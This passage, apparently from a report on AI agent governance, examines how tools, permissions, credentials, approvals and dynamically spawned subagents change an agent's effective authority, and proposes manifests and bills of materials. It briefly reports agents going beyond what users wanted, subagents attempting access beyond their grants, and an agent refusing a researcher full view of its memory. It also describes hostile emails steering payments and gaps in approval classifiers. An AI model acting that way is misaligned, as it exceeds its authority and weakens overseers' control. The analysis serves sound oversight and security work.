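Reading an agent's notes is the simplest way to find out what it has stored, but the notes often concern people who never agreed to be in them. The assistant's memory could include suppliers' bank details, a customer's late payments and remarks about the clerk. Most firms would not consider publishing it with the card. Even inside one firm, stored information can reach the wrong person. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of a medical office assistant that answers one patient's question with details from another patient's record.

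Keeping a private log is more realistic. Zhang and colleagues point out that current memory systems keep no record of the text they assembled for the model, so nobody can replay a failure with the same input. If the assistant pays a false invoice, the firm would need the notes that were in that request, not just the notes in the file a week later. A log that detailed would duplicate everything sensitive in the memory. The firm could restrict who reads it, delete it after a fixed period, and give outsiders only the number, types and dates of the notes, or a hash that changes whenever the contents do.

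Keeping a log makes information harder to delete, because a record of what was removed normally contains the deleted text. When a researcher asked to inspect Ash's memory file after the names were gone, Ash refused to show the whole file but offered a record of what it had removed.

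## Tools and permissions that change during use

Whether the note about the cleaning company could lead to a payment depended on how the payment tool handled approval. Other actions depend on similar conditions. For the invoice assistant to delete an email, four things have to be true at once:

- Tool: the harness offers the model an operation that deletes email.
- Permission: the harness's rules let the assistant use that operation.
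- Credential: the mail system accepts the key or token that comes with the call, and that token covers deletion.
- Approval: a person or an automatic reviewer has agreed to this particular deletion, or the rules don't require anyone to.

An agent's effective authority is everything that meets all four conditions at a given moment, including what it can do through subagents. Leaving subagents aside, it is the overlap of four sets of actions:

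E<sub>t</sub> = T<sub>t</sub> ∩ P<sub>t</sub> ∩ C<sub>t</sub> ∩ A<sub>t</sub>

T<sub>t</sub> is the set of actions that the agent's tools can perform at time t, and P<sub>t</sub>, C<sub>t</sub> and A<sub>t</sub> are the sets of actions that its permissions, credentials and approvals allow. Each set can change while the others stay the same, and different people often control them. For example, the company that runs a tool server may add an operation, or an administrator may forbid one. A clerk may approve a request at ten o'clock and refuse a similar one at eleven. If a token expires on Sunday night, the assistant can't read its mail on Monday, even though its tools and permissions are the same as on Friday.

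Since an action needs all four, a change to one set may have no effect until much later. Suppose the assistant's token has allowed deletion since installation, but the assistant can't delete anything until the server's operator adds a delete operation. An auditor who looks only at that day's changes will find the new operation but miss the token's existing permission.

### How an agent learns what tools it has

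The operator of an MCP server writes the definitions of its tools, and the harness fetches them. The Model Context Protocol specification sets out the exchange:

1. The client, which is the part of the harness that talks to servers, requests the tool list.
2. The server returns the tools currently available to that client. Besides its name, description and inputs, a tool may have annotations, such as a hint that it only reads data or that it can destroy data.
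3. The harness passes the definitions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server.
4. If the list changes, a server that supports change notices should send one, and the client can then request the list again.

A server may also return different tool lists for different credentials, showing an agent only the tools its token covers. In that case, widening a credential's permissions also gives the agent new tools.

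The current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), released on 28 July, lets a server specify how long a client may reuse a stored copy of its tool list. The server sends change notices only to clients that have asked for them. Some clients have ignored the notices. The thread *MCP*, on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, explains the problem. A server may offer only a login tool until the user signs in, or add tools after detecting the type of project. If the client ignores the notice, the user has to restart the session to get the new tools.

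Under the specification, clients must not trust annotations unless they trust the server, but approval can still depend on them. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex always requires approval before calling a tool with a "destructive" annotation. That rule would not apply if the mailbox server's operator added "delete" without the annotation.

A tool definition has no field for a version number, so a tool can keep its name while its description, inputs or behaviour change. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its "execute_command" tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other input. The next version also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a developer would call the update backward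 compatible. But the agent could now choose the shell, and a user's rule about which commands are safe may assume a particular one.

Ameur and colleagues then checked whether eight products would ask users to approve a tool again after its inputs had widened. They ran four against a test server that changed its file-reading tool mid-session, keeping the name and description but removing a restriction and adding a web address as an input. For the rest, they relied on source code or documentation. None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine asked again, and the documentation for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, described no such check. VS Code, for instance, stores approvals under an identifier based on the tool's name, so an earlier approval can still apply after the tool becomes more powerful.

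An operator can also change what the server does without changing the definition, and comparing definitions will not reveal this. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that a server may behave quite differently after an audit, because the protocol cannot pin a tool description to a version.

### How often tool servers change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and removed another 22.1%. In a separate test, the researchers had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers, and the task scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by about 14%. The invoice assistant's test score could fall in the same way.

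Many changes to tools give agents new options. Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 servers and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's inputs changed between releases. In 580 of them, every old call still worked, and 412 of those widened what the tool would accept. At least 76 added or widened an input that determines what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. An automatic count flagged 84 such changes, and 62 of them came from just two packages. Tools changed much less often in the official example servers (87 changes across 337 pairs of releases) than in popular third-party ones (1,110 across 228 pairs).

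Two studies of the public MCP registry report different rates of change over different periods. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) used records going back eleven months and found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or network address. The servers that changed make up about 21% of the whole registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description.

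Changes are also concentrated in a small share of servers. Three quarters of the servers that Bharti observed often enough never changed in 89 days, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Applying the average daily rate to every server would have predicted changes in 35.8% of entries within a month, three times the true figure. The formula for prompts has the same weakness.

Neither study tracked changes to the tools themselves. For each server, the registry stores a description of at most 100 characters and no tool definitions, so a buyer can't look up there what a server's tools did in September. Kraishan did find 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but users can't tell a routine move from a takeover by checking the registry.

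Tools also disappear. Liu and colleagues tested remotely hosted servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 servers on the open internet were missing from a second scan three days later, though this is a single comparison and some of the servers may have come back. A card that lists a tool is therefore not good evidence that the agent can still use it.

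### How permissions change in use

In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks before it runs most commands. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, approve it and switch to automatic approval, or refuse. According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a command saves a rule in the project's settings that applies to all later sessions in that project. The equivalent choice for a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

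A saved rule can allow more than its author expects because rules match the text of a command. Devbox is a tool that runs other commands in a prepared environment, so a rule that allows anything beginning with "devbox run" also allows a command that deletes files if it comes after those words. Users can edit the rules while Claude is working, and a change applies from the next tool call. The harness enforces the rules, so a line such as "never delete files" in an instruction file affects what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows.

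A permission mode changes many of these answers at once. Besides manual mode, Claude Code has modes that accept file edits, restrict the agent to planning, hand most decisions to a classifier (auto mode) or skip nearly all prompts (bypass mode). OpenAI's Codex has a similar range of approval policies and lets users choose whether a person or a reviewing agent handles the requests.

The same permission rule can have different effects in different modes. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let commands skip the classifier. When the user returns to manual mode, the broad rule applies again, and a Python program that the classifier would have reviewed runs without review. In bypass mode, an agent built with Claude Code's kit can edit files and run commands even if the developer listed "Read" as the only allowed tool. Anthropic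 warns that the list only approves the named tools in advance, and bypass mode approves all the others. Deny rules still apply in every mode.

The maker can also change the starting mode. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, versions 2.1.283 and later use it by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. A user who had never chosen a mode went from approving most commands to approving few, though a notice in the program announced the change.

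Administrators can override users' choices. They can turn off auto mode in Claude Code, and a session already using it leaves the mode when the new setting arrives. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes rules that make Codex replace a forbidden setting with a permitted one and notify the user. An administrator can also limit Codex to approved tool servers, which Codex checks by name and identity. If an approved server adds a delete operation, its name and identity stay the same, so this check alone would not catch the addition.

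Access tokens often have an expiry time and a list of scopes, the kinds of operation they allow. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, March 2026) proposed code for one of MCP's official software kits that would check a token's scopes before each tool runs. If the scopes didn't cover the tool, the client could request a broader token. An agent could then start a task with read access and finish it with write access. This is safer than giving it write access from the start, but a document that listed only the original scope would be wrong by the end of the task.

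### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. According to the August post, 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

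Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test their attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

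Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not risking their own files, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. The classifier also did worse on a small set of real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it took a request to tidy up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

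In an illustrative snapshot OpenAI gives of its own Codex use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to go outside the sandbox, and an automatic reviewer approved 713 of them. The figures don't show how many of the 713 a careful person would have refused.

According to the invoice assistant's card, a clerk approves payments above $500. To judge how much protection this step gives, an auditor would also need to know how many requests the clerk sees in a day and how many the clerk refuses.

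### Authority drift in the accounts department

Authority drift is a change in an agent's effective authority while the model and application code stay the same. Dutta and Moharir use the term "agentic authority drift" for changes in an agent's declared set-up, such as a new tool or the removal of an approval step. Their format has separate fields for tool permissions, credential scope and approval, so software can compare two versions of a set-up, but it can find only the changes that somebody has recorded.

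Suppose the invoice assistant's mailbox tool comes from an outside company's server. The harness requires the clerk's approval before any call that changes a mailbox. The tool only reads the accounts mailbox, but the assistant's token gives full access to it because that was the easiest option at installation. The table shows the assistant's authority over email through three invented changes.

| Event | Condition that changes | Effective authority over email | The card |
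|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September: delivery | None | Reads the accounts mailbox; sends email | "Reads the accounts mailbox and the ledger; sends email" |
| 5 October: the server's operator adds "delete" to the mailbox tool | Tool | As before, and deletes messages in the accounts mailbox if the clerk approves each deletion | Unchanged |
| 12 October: the clerk clicks "always allow" | Approval | As before, but deletes messages in the accounts mailbox without asking | Unchanged |
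| 2 November: an administrator widens the token to every mailbox in the firm | Credential | Reads and deletes messages in every mailbox without asking; sends email | Unchanged |

Each decision had a sensible reason. Other customers had asked the server's operator for a delete option. The clerk was tired of approving the removal of duplicate newsletters. The administrator had noticed that suppliers sometimes sent invoices to individual staff, and thought of the mailbox tool as a way to read email. Together, these decisions let the assistant delete the managing director's email, which nobody had decided it should be able to do.

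If the token had allowed only reading, the mail system would have refused every deletion in October, whatever the clerk clicked. A new token with full access to all mailboxes would then have put the two earlier changes into effect on 2 November. The administrator's log would show one change, but its effect would also have depended on two other people's decisions.

Drift can also reduce authority. If the token expires in December and nobody renews it, the assistant can't read any email, and the card overstates its access.

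### What two harmless tools can do together

A complete list of an agent's tools can leave out what the agent can do by combining them. Suppose the invoice assistant gets a new tool that updates suppliers' contact and bank details in the ledger. The new tool can't move money, and the payment tool pays only into the account recorded for the supplier. With both, the assistant can pay up to $500 into any account without approval. A fraudster would only need to send an email that looks like a supplier's notice of new bank details.

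Combining tools can also expose confidential information. An agent with one tool that reads the payroll file and another that sends email can send everyone's salary to an outsider, which neither tool could do alone. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish tools that retrieve information from tools that change something, and they treat an agent's access to sensitive data separately. The separation is useful because a wider credential can let a previously harmless reading tool retrieve data that the agent could then leak, even though the list of tools hasn't changed.

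*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists harm from a combination of authorised actions among the features that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on simpler language models. Checking every combination becomes laborious as tools are added. Five tools form 10 pairs, and the 20 tools in Claude Code's latest captured release form 190, not counting longer sequences. Most pairs are harmless, but a tool's definition doesn't show which ones are harmful, and the people who wrote the two tools may not know of each other.

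Approving one action at a time gives limited protection. The clerk might reasonably approve a change of bank details on Tuesday and not connect it with a $480 payment on Thursday, which needs no approval. Claude Code's auto mode has an advantage because its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls as well as the action under review. It doesn't receive the results of those calls, because they might contain hostile text. Its input would therefore show that the agent had opened an email before changing the bank details, but not that the email came from a fraudster.

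## Subagents created during a task

The formula for effective authority left out what an agent can do through its subagents. On 30 November, the building firm's copy of the invoice assistant starts a subagent for each supplier. The maker can describe these subagents on the card if somebody designed them beforehand, but if the assistant designs them while it works, the maker can describe only how it creates them.

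### Subagents designed before or during a task

A predefined subagent exists as a file before the task begins. In the code-improver example from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the file contains a name, a description of when to use the subagent, a list of three tools that only read or search files, a choice of model, and a short prompt. Willison's *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* describes OpenAI's version as very similar.

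A maker could copy a subagent's definition file into a card, but the subagent that runs may still differ from it. In Claude Code, an edit to the file takes effect the next time the parent agent delegates to the subagent, and the parent can choose another model when it starts the subagent. A developer can also give the subagent its own persistent memory, which grows from one conversation to the next.

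An on-demand subagent has no file of its own until the parent needs it. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe any agent as four parts:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

Each time it delegates, the main agent, called the orchestrator, sets the subagent's instruction (I), context (C), tools (T) and model (M). The orchestrator can't act on files or websites itself, so it either delegates or finishes. With Gemini 3 Flash, this system solved 80% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, on the first attempt. The best of the other systems tested with that model solved 66%.

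*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an "agent swarm" using nearly the same four parts. One orchestrator creates subagents with different roles, models, tools and contexts, and several can work at once. A swarm differs from older multi-agent systems in that nobody fixes its members before it starts. A card for a swarm could list the models and tools available to the orchestrator, but it could not list the subagents.

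In *OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the parent writes a configuration for each subagent, and agents can write new tools during a task. The software keeps the new subagents in a pool that a parent can search before it creates another, so a subagent designed for one task can already be defined when the next begins.

Claude Code has a comparable feature called dynamic workflows, in which Claude writes a script that starts and coordinates subagents. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* calls this writing a custom harness. The user can save a script as a command and run it again. Anthropic also stores each run's script in a file, so a user can compare two runs line by line. The file describes well how one job was organised, but it exists only once the job has begun.

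### One spawn, step by step

Suppose the invoice assistant's harness combines the four parts from AOrchestra with Claude Code's rules on what a subagent receives. At five o'clock on 30 November, the assistant reaches the timber merchant.

1. The model requests the tool that starts a subagent and supplies the four parts. The instruction is to compare the merchant's November statement with the ledger. The context is the statement, the tools can read the ledger and the mailbox, and the model is a cheap one.
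2. The harness checks how many subagents are already running and how deeply they are nested. It fills in anything the parent left out. In Claude Code, a subagent without its own list of tools inherits most of the parent's.
3. The harness builds the subagent's first request from its prompt, the task message and the project's instruction files. The request leaves out the parent's conversation and saved notes. If the clerk said at lunch that one delivery was in dispute, the subagent knows this only if the assistant included it in the task message.
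4. The subagent runs its own loop. It reads the ledger, searches the mailbox and finds an invoice that nobody has entered. The harness checks each tool call against the permissions.
5. After forty seconds the subagent returns a summary, which the harness adds to the parent's conversation. In AOrchestra, the result usually also includes relevant files and any error messages.

The assistant wrote the subagent's instruction and chose its context just before the subagent started. Next month, with the same tools and settings, it might write a different instruction and choose different context.

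An agent can brief its subagents poorly and still reach the right answer. In *DynaFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,257 examples in which a model wrote a program to coordinate subagents and reached the correct final answer. They had another model look for faults in the delegation, such as presenting an unsupported claim as fact or steering a checker towards an expected answer. Only 712 passed. The exact share is uncertain because a model made these judgments, but the result suggests that testing only final answers can miss a good deal about how an agent briefs its subagents.

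### Published limits on number and depth

Some developers publish limits on how many subagents can run at once and how many layers they can form. The table uses Anthropic's documentation as of 29 November 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* and *Multi-agent*, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, and *Agent Swarm* by Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. The workflow figures come from *Ingest*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for the preview version. A dash means these pages list no limit.

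| Product | Layers below the main agent | Running at once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagents | 3 by default | 20 by default | No limit per session |
| Claude Code, dynamic workflows (preview) | — | 16 | 1,000 per run |
| Codex | 1 by default | 6 threads by default | — |
| OpenAI's API, multi-agent mode | No fixed limit | 3 by default | No fixed limit |
| OpenClaw | 5 by default | 5 per agent session by default | — |
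| Kimi Agent Swarm | — | 300 | — |

A session can create many more subagents in total than it can run at once. If every subagent lasted forty seconds, a Claude Code session that kept all 20 places full would run 1,800 in an hour. Nesting also multiplies the number. If each OpenClaw agent had five children down to the fifth layer, and no other limit applied, 3,905 subagents could be active at once.

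Some limits on subagents have changed within months. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* reports that on 9 June Claude Code began to allow subagents to create their own subagents, up to five levels deep, while Anthropic's documentation still described this as impossible. By late November the default was three levels. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gave a maximum of 100 subagents for the version launched in January, and the April version raised it to 300.

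Whether an agent starts any subagents can depend on one line of text. In OpenAI's API, a developer can tell the model not to start subagents unless the user explicitly asks, or to use them whenever parallel work would materially help. The June documentation for Codex describes only the first instruction. If the invoice assistant's maker switched from the first to the second, the limits on the card would still be correct, but the assistant might go from no subagents a month to hundreds.

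### Counting the possible subagents

Suppose an agent has 20 tools, as Claude Code did in its latest captured release. When it creates a subagent, it can include or leave out each one. The number of possible tool sets, counting the empty one, is

2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576

With three models to choose from, there are 3,145,728 combinations of model and tool set, even before the parent writes a prompt or selects any context. Two subagents working together could have about 1.1 trillion pairs of tool sets. Nobody could list all of these in a document, let alone test them.

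The number overstates the problem, because most of the combinations will never occur. In Li and colleagues' DynaFlow experiments, the main agent answered 47% of questions without a workflow when it could choose, and used an average of 3.44 subagent roles per question. A maker could publish figures like these for typical work.

The maker could also describe the rule for creating subagents instead of the individual subagents. For instance, the card might state that the assistant can run up to ten at a time, and that none of them can make a payment, start another subagent or use a tool the assistant lacks. Removing the payment tool still leaves 524,288 possible tool sets, but the card's statement is true of all of them. OpenAI's *Agents* describes a stored record that works this way, with one field for whether the agent may use subagents and another for how many may run at once.

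Like the $10,000 payment ceiling, such a rule works for permissions if software enforces it, but the maker still has to check that it is true. A subagent can sometimes do more than its parent. In Claude Code, for example, a developer can connect a subagent to a tool server that the main conversation can't use. Anthropic recommends this as a way to keep a server's tool descriptions out of the main conversation. The main agent can then do things through the subagent that it couldn't do directly, so a card listing only the main agent's own tools would understate its effective authority. A rule for single subagents also may not cover what many of them do together, such as how much they spend in total.

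The rule is less informative about behaviour. When Li and colleagues required every question to go through a workflow, the system answered 75.9% correctly before they trained the main agent and 88.1% afterwards. The subagents' model and the software stayed the same, so a description of only those parts would have been identical for both systems. The maker of an agent like this has to test the whole system, and repeat the tests when the orchestrator's model or prompt changes. Ruan and colleagues changed only the prompt, by having another model rewrite the orchestrator's instructions over several rounds. The average cost fell by 18.5% and accuracy rose slightly.

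### What a subagent inherits

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, May 2026) sets out what should hold when one agent creates another. In its model, every subagent has exactly one parent. If every chain of parents leads back to the main agent, the agents form a tree, and an auditor can follow a single path from any subagent up to the top.

Each subagent has a role and a set of powers, such as starting other agents or talking to the user. It either exists for one limited task or persists. It starts with all of its parent agent's memory, a part that the parent selects, or none of it. A correct system has to meet conditions on memory, resources and termination.

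- Memory: with full inheritance, b's memory must lie within a's, written m(b) ⊆ m(a). With partial inheritance, it must lie within the part that a selected. With no inheritance, b gets nothing from a.
- Resources: Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)). The role of b is ρ(b), and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of tools and services authorised for that role.
- Termination: an agent may stop b only if it has the power to stop agents and is either b's parent or the main agent.

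The memory condition affects which subagents see the assistant's note that the cleaning company's invoices are always fine. Under full inheritance, every subagent the assistant starts would receive the note, including those that deal with other suppliers. Under partial inheritance, the assistant would choose whether to pass it on. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent doesn't receive the parent's saved notes, but a "fork", a subagent that continues from a copy of the parent's conversation, sees any notes in that conversation. Fork mode is on by default, so Claude can choose either kind. An auditor would need to know which kind each subagent was to tell which ones had read the note.

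The resource condition depends on the subagent's role, not its parent's access, so a subagent with a privileged role could satisfy it while having more access than its parent. This suits a specialist that handles payroll for a general assistant, but somebody has to decide whether the assistant may create subagents with that role.

Cai and colleagues identified four classes of fault:

- subagents that inherit memory without restriction
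- missing controls on the resources a subagent can use
- copies of memory that drift apart after the subagent starts
- agents that can stop other agents they have no authority over

The researchers confirmed all four faults in a standard installation of OpenClaw and repeated the tests with models from five more vendors. They conclude that the faults lie in the framework, so replacing the model wouldn't fix them. For the same reason, the model's card is a poor place to look for them.

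Permissions can diverge in the same way as memory. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a subagent keeps a copy of the rules that applied to the person whose request led to its creation, even if an administrator changes those rules while the subagent is running. Other restrictions, such as those on the sandbox, follow the current settings. If the clerk's request starts a subagent at five o'clock and the administrator forbids the clerk to use the mailbox tool ten minutes later, that subagent may keep using the tool, although a new one could not.

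Codex and Claude Code apply some of the parent's current settings to subagents. OpenAI explains that when Codex starts a subagent, it reapplies any sandbox and approval choices the user has made during the session, even if the subagent's file sets different defaults. In Claude Code, if the main conversation is in auto mode, bypass mode or the mode that accepts file edits, its subagents run in that mode too, regardless of what their files specify. A file may therefore specify a cautious mode that its author intended but the subagent doesn't use.

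Authority can also pass from a subagent to its parent. When a background subagent in Claude Code needs approval, the prompt appears in the main session. If the user's answer covers the rest of the session, it also applies to the main conversation. Clicking "always allow" for a subagent that finishes in ten seconds therefore gives the main agent the same permission until the session ends.

### How much access models give their subagents

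When a model designs subagents, it also decides what they can access. *CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this. It tested twelve models on the same 41 simulated projects in fields such as law, medicine and engineering, and gave them a fixed set of subagent models. The main agent could read only text, so it had to delegate work on images and audio. The main agent also chose each subagent's tools and which files the subagent could open.

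The researchers compared what each subagent received with what it used. The table shows seven of the twelve models. The last column counts how often each model ran a subagent or a workflow over the whole test.

| Main agent | Share of granted tools used | Share of granted files opened | Subagent and workflow runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 76.4% | 49.2% | 581 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9% | 47.5% | 383 |
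| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.9% | 46.3% | 561 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 45.7% | 683 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.4% | 44.4% | 519 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.4% | 36.6% | 545 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 11.7% | 168 |

On average, no model's subagents opened even half of the files they were given. The models did better when the right choice was obvious. All except GLM-4.7-Flash withheld file-changing tools from read-only subagents at least 92% of the time. Xiong and colleagues found no gain in completed tasks from giving subagents more access.

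Some of the unused half was reasonable to grant, because a subagent searching for an unknown file needs access to files it may never open. A manager who asks someone to find a contract in a cabinet similarly has to hand over the whole cabinet. But the projects also included irrelevant folders that a careful manager would have held back, and a subagent misled by a hostile document could reach everything it had been granted, whether or not it needed it.

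The subagents also tried to go beyond the access they were granted. They made an average of 0.48 such attempts each when GPT-5.5 was the main agent and 5.78 when DeepSeek V4 Pro was, although they opened a similar share of the files they were given. The subagents ran on the same models in both cases, so the difference presumably comes from what the main agent told them to do and which files it gave them. If the invoice assistant's maker replaced the main model, the subagents could behave differently even if nobody changed them.

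Gao and colleagues tested orchestration more broadly, on 400 problems of eight types, but did not measure excess permissions. GPT-5.4 had the highest average accuracy, at 50.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 43.5%. The weakest orchestrator, a small Qwen model, averaged 25.2%. When another model graded the process, the main agents did worst at combining the subagents' results. This matters for the invoice assistant because the clerk sees only the combined answer, which may not mention the missing timber invoice even if a subagent correctly reported it.

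Neither benchmark includes GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better. The file figures come from one run per model, with fairly small subagent models. Xiong and colleagues note that weaker workers could lead even a careful manager to grant too much access. Still, the shortfall appears in all twelve models. A maker that leaves these choices to the model should expect it to grant some unnecessary access, and should set a firm limit in the harness.

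### Whether a forty-second subagent needs an identity

The subagent that checked the timber merchant's statement ran for forty seconds. Giving it its own registry entry would be pointless, because it might be gone by the time another firm's software looked it up.

A subagent's effects can last much longer than the subagent itself. Suppose it also had the email tool and sent the merchant the wrong balance. Every subagent uses the assistant's mailbox credential, so the mail system's log shows only that the assistant sent the message. To find out what went wrong, the firm needs to know which subagent sent the message, what instruction that subagent had and what it had read, and only the harness can have recorded those details.

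A readable name isn't enough to identify the right subagent. In Codex, several subagents of the same type can have different nicknames, but these are for display only. In Claude Code, a new subagent can reuse an earlier one's name. The harness then rejects a message meant for the earlier subagent, but the parent can still reach that subagent by its unique ID if it is running. OpenAI's API uses path names such as "/root/reviewer/tester", which also record which agent started each subagent.

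The products differ in what they keep after a subagent finishes. OpenSage deletes the copy of the subagent that ran but keeps a record of the run in its memory graph. OpenClaw writes a subagent's role and scope of control into the session's data when the subagent starts. Claude Code saves a full transcript of each subagent and deletes it after 30 days by default. If the merchant noticed the wrong balance on its next monthly statement, in early January, the transcript from 30 November would already be gone.

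The subagent may also run again after its first forty seconds. Claude can send a message to a finished subagent, which then resumes under the same ID with its full history. The assistant could message the timber merchant's subagent on 2 December, and the subagent would still have everything it read in November. An auditor who treated the two runs as separate agents would miss where the subagent's information came from.

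How much identity a subagent needs depends mostly on what it can do. If it only reads files and returns a summary, a unique ID and a transcript linked to the parent's are probably enough. If it can pay suppliers or send email, the ID should also appear in the records of those payments and messages. The firm could also give the subagent its own credential, which expires when it finishes. The bank or mail system could then tell it apart from other subagents, and an administrator could revoke its access without stopping the month-end work.

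## Capability manifests and bills of materials

The maker of the invoice assistant can't list the notes the assistant will write or the subagents it will start, but can set limits that apply to all of them. A capability manifest is a machine-readable declaration of the most an agent may do, which software can check or enforce. The table compares it with three other kinds of document.

| Document | Purpose | Example for the invoice assistant |
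|---|---|---|
| Card | Describes the system and its tests | Matched 490 of 500 past invoices to the correct ledger entry |
| Bill of materials | Lists the parts | Payment tool, version 1.2, and the company that supplies it |
| Policy | Commands or forbids | Tell the finance manager the same day about any payment to a new supplier |
| Capability manifest | Sets an upper limit | Payments without approval: at most $500 each |

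A manifest's value to an auditor depends on what software does with it. A declared manifest is only a file, and nothing happens if the agent exceeds it. With a checked manifest, software compares the file with something else, such as last month's version or the agent's settings, and reports the differences. With an enforced manifest, a program outside the model refuses any action the file doesn't allow. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes a strict form of enforcement, in which software uses the manifest to build the functions an agent can call, so the agent has no function for an operation the manifest omits.

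### A manifest for the invoice assistant

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an illustrative manifest for a tool server that handles files. It contains the server's identity and version, its operations and their inputs, the permissions it requests, a time limit and the publisher's signature. A manifest for the invoice assistant could look much the same:

```yaml
agent: invoice-assistant 1.0
valid_until: 2026-12-31
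allow:
  mailbox: read, accounts mailbox only
  ledger: read
  email: send
  payments: up to $500 each; up to $10,000 each with approval
subagents:
  running_at_once: 10
  permissions: no more than the assistant's own
everything_else: deny
signed_by: finance manager
```

The harness can compare a $312 payment with the payments line in the manifest, but it can do little with the card's warning that nobody tested the assistant on deceptive emails. The manifest has no test results and doesn't show whether the assistant pays the right supplier. Its signature shows who approved the limits and that nobody has altered them since, but not that any program enforces them.

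### An inventory of an agent's authority

AgentRiskBOM, a format Dutta and Moharir published in June 2026, is a bill of materials that records permissions as well as parts. Its fields fall into ten groups, shown here with example entries for the invoice assistant.

| Field group | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose and version |
| Model | Provider, model name and version |
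| Prompts and policy | Hash of instructions 1.0; who may change them |
| Tools | Payment tool, its source, permissions and risk tier |
| Memory and data | Text notes, the sensitivity of the data, how long notes last |
| Orchestration | Harness, maximum number of steps, network access |
| Autonomy and authority | Approval above $500; emergency stop |
| Other agents | Whether subagents share memory and identity |
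| Audit | Which prompts, tool calls and approvals the harness logs |
| Provenance | Who generated the record and when |

A hash changes whenever the text does, so a company can use one to show, without publishing its prompt, that the prompt hasn't changed. The company can also mark a field as unknown or not applicable.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the AgentRiskBOM format for 13 open-source agents, including the coding agent Aider and the general-purpose AutoGPT. In their comparison with older formats, AgentRiskBOM scored 14 out of 16, while software inventories scored 1.0, AI-system inventories 1.5 and machine-learning model inventories 2.0. AgentRiskBOM lost points mainly on training data, software packages and model details, for which it refers readers to the older inventories.

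Two of the 16 items they chose, a comparison of versions by risk and a score for "forensic readiness", are features of their own software. The older formats scored zero on 13 items, but another team's list could have shown a much smaller gap.

To test whether the format could reveal authority drift, the researchers made 33 random changes to the agents' records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their software found all 33 and correctly identified the type of each. The test was fairly easy because every change was in the records, and the software only had to compare two structured files. The software would have missed the "delete" operation of 5 October because nobody recorded it.

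The auditability scores, which measure how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, were low. They are based on factors such as logging, log retention and control over prompt changes. Coding agents had the highest average, at 34.6 out of 100, and document-search agents had the lowest, at 21.0. The project's separate risk scores are better for ranking agents than for labelling them, because a second scoring formula ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same risk label only 46% of the time.

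Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate entries. If the payment tool lets the model itself record that staff have approved a payment, an entry stating that payments above $500 require human approval would pass every automatic check and still be wrong.

### The hash of initial memory

Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that adds things no software package contains, such as the system prompt and the agent's starting memory. The required fields include the model's name and version, each tool's version, and a hash of the system prompt "at load time". A hash of the initial memory is optional. Customers can't compute a hash of a closed model's weights, so the provider would issue a certificate that ties the model's name to a specific version. Chu offers a schema and a validator, but presents the proposal as a concept and leaves software for generating these records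 to future work.

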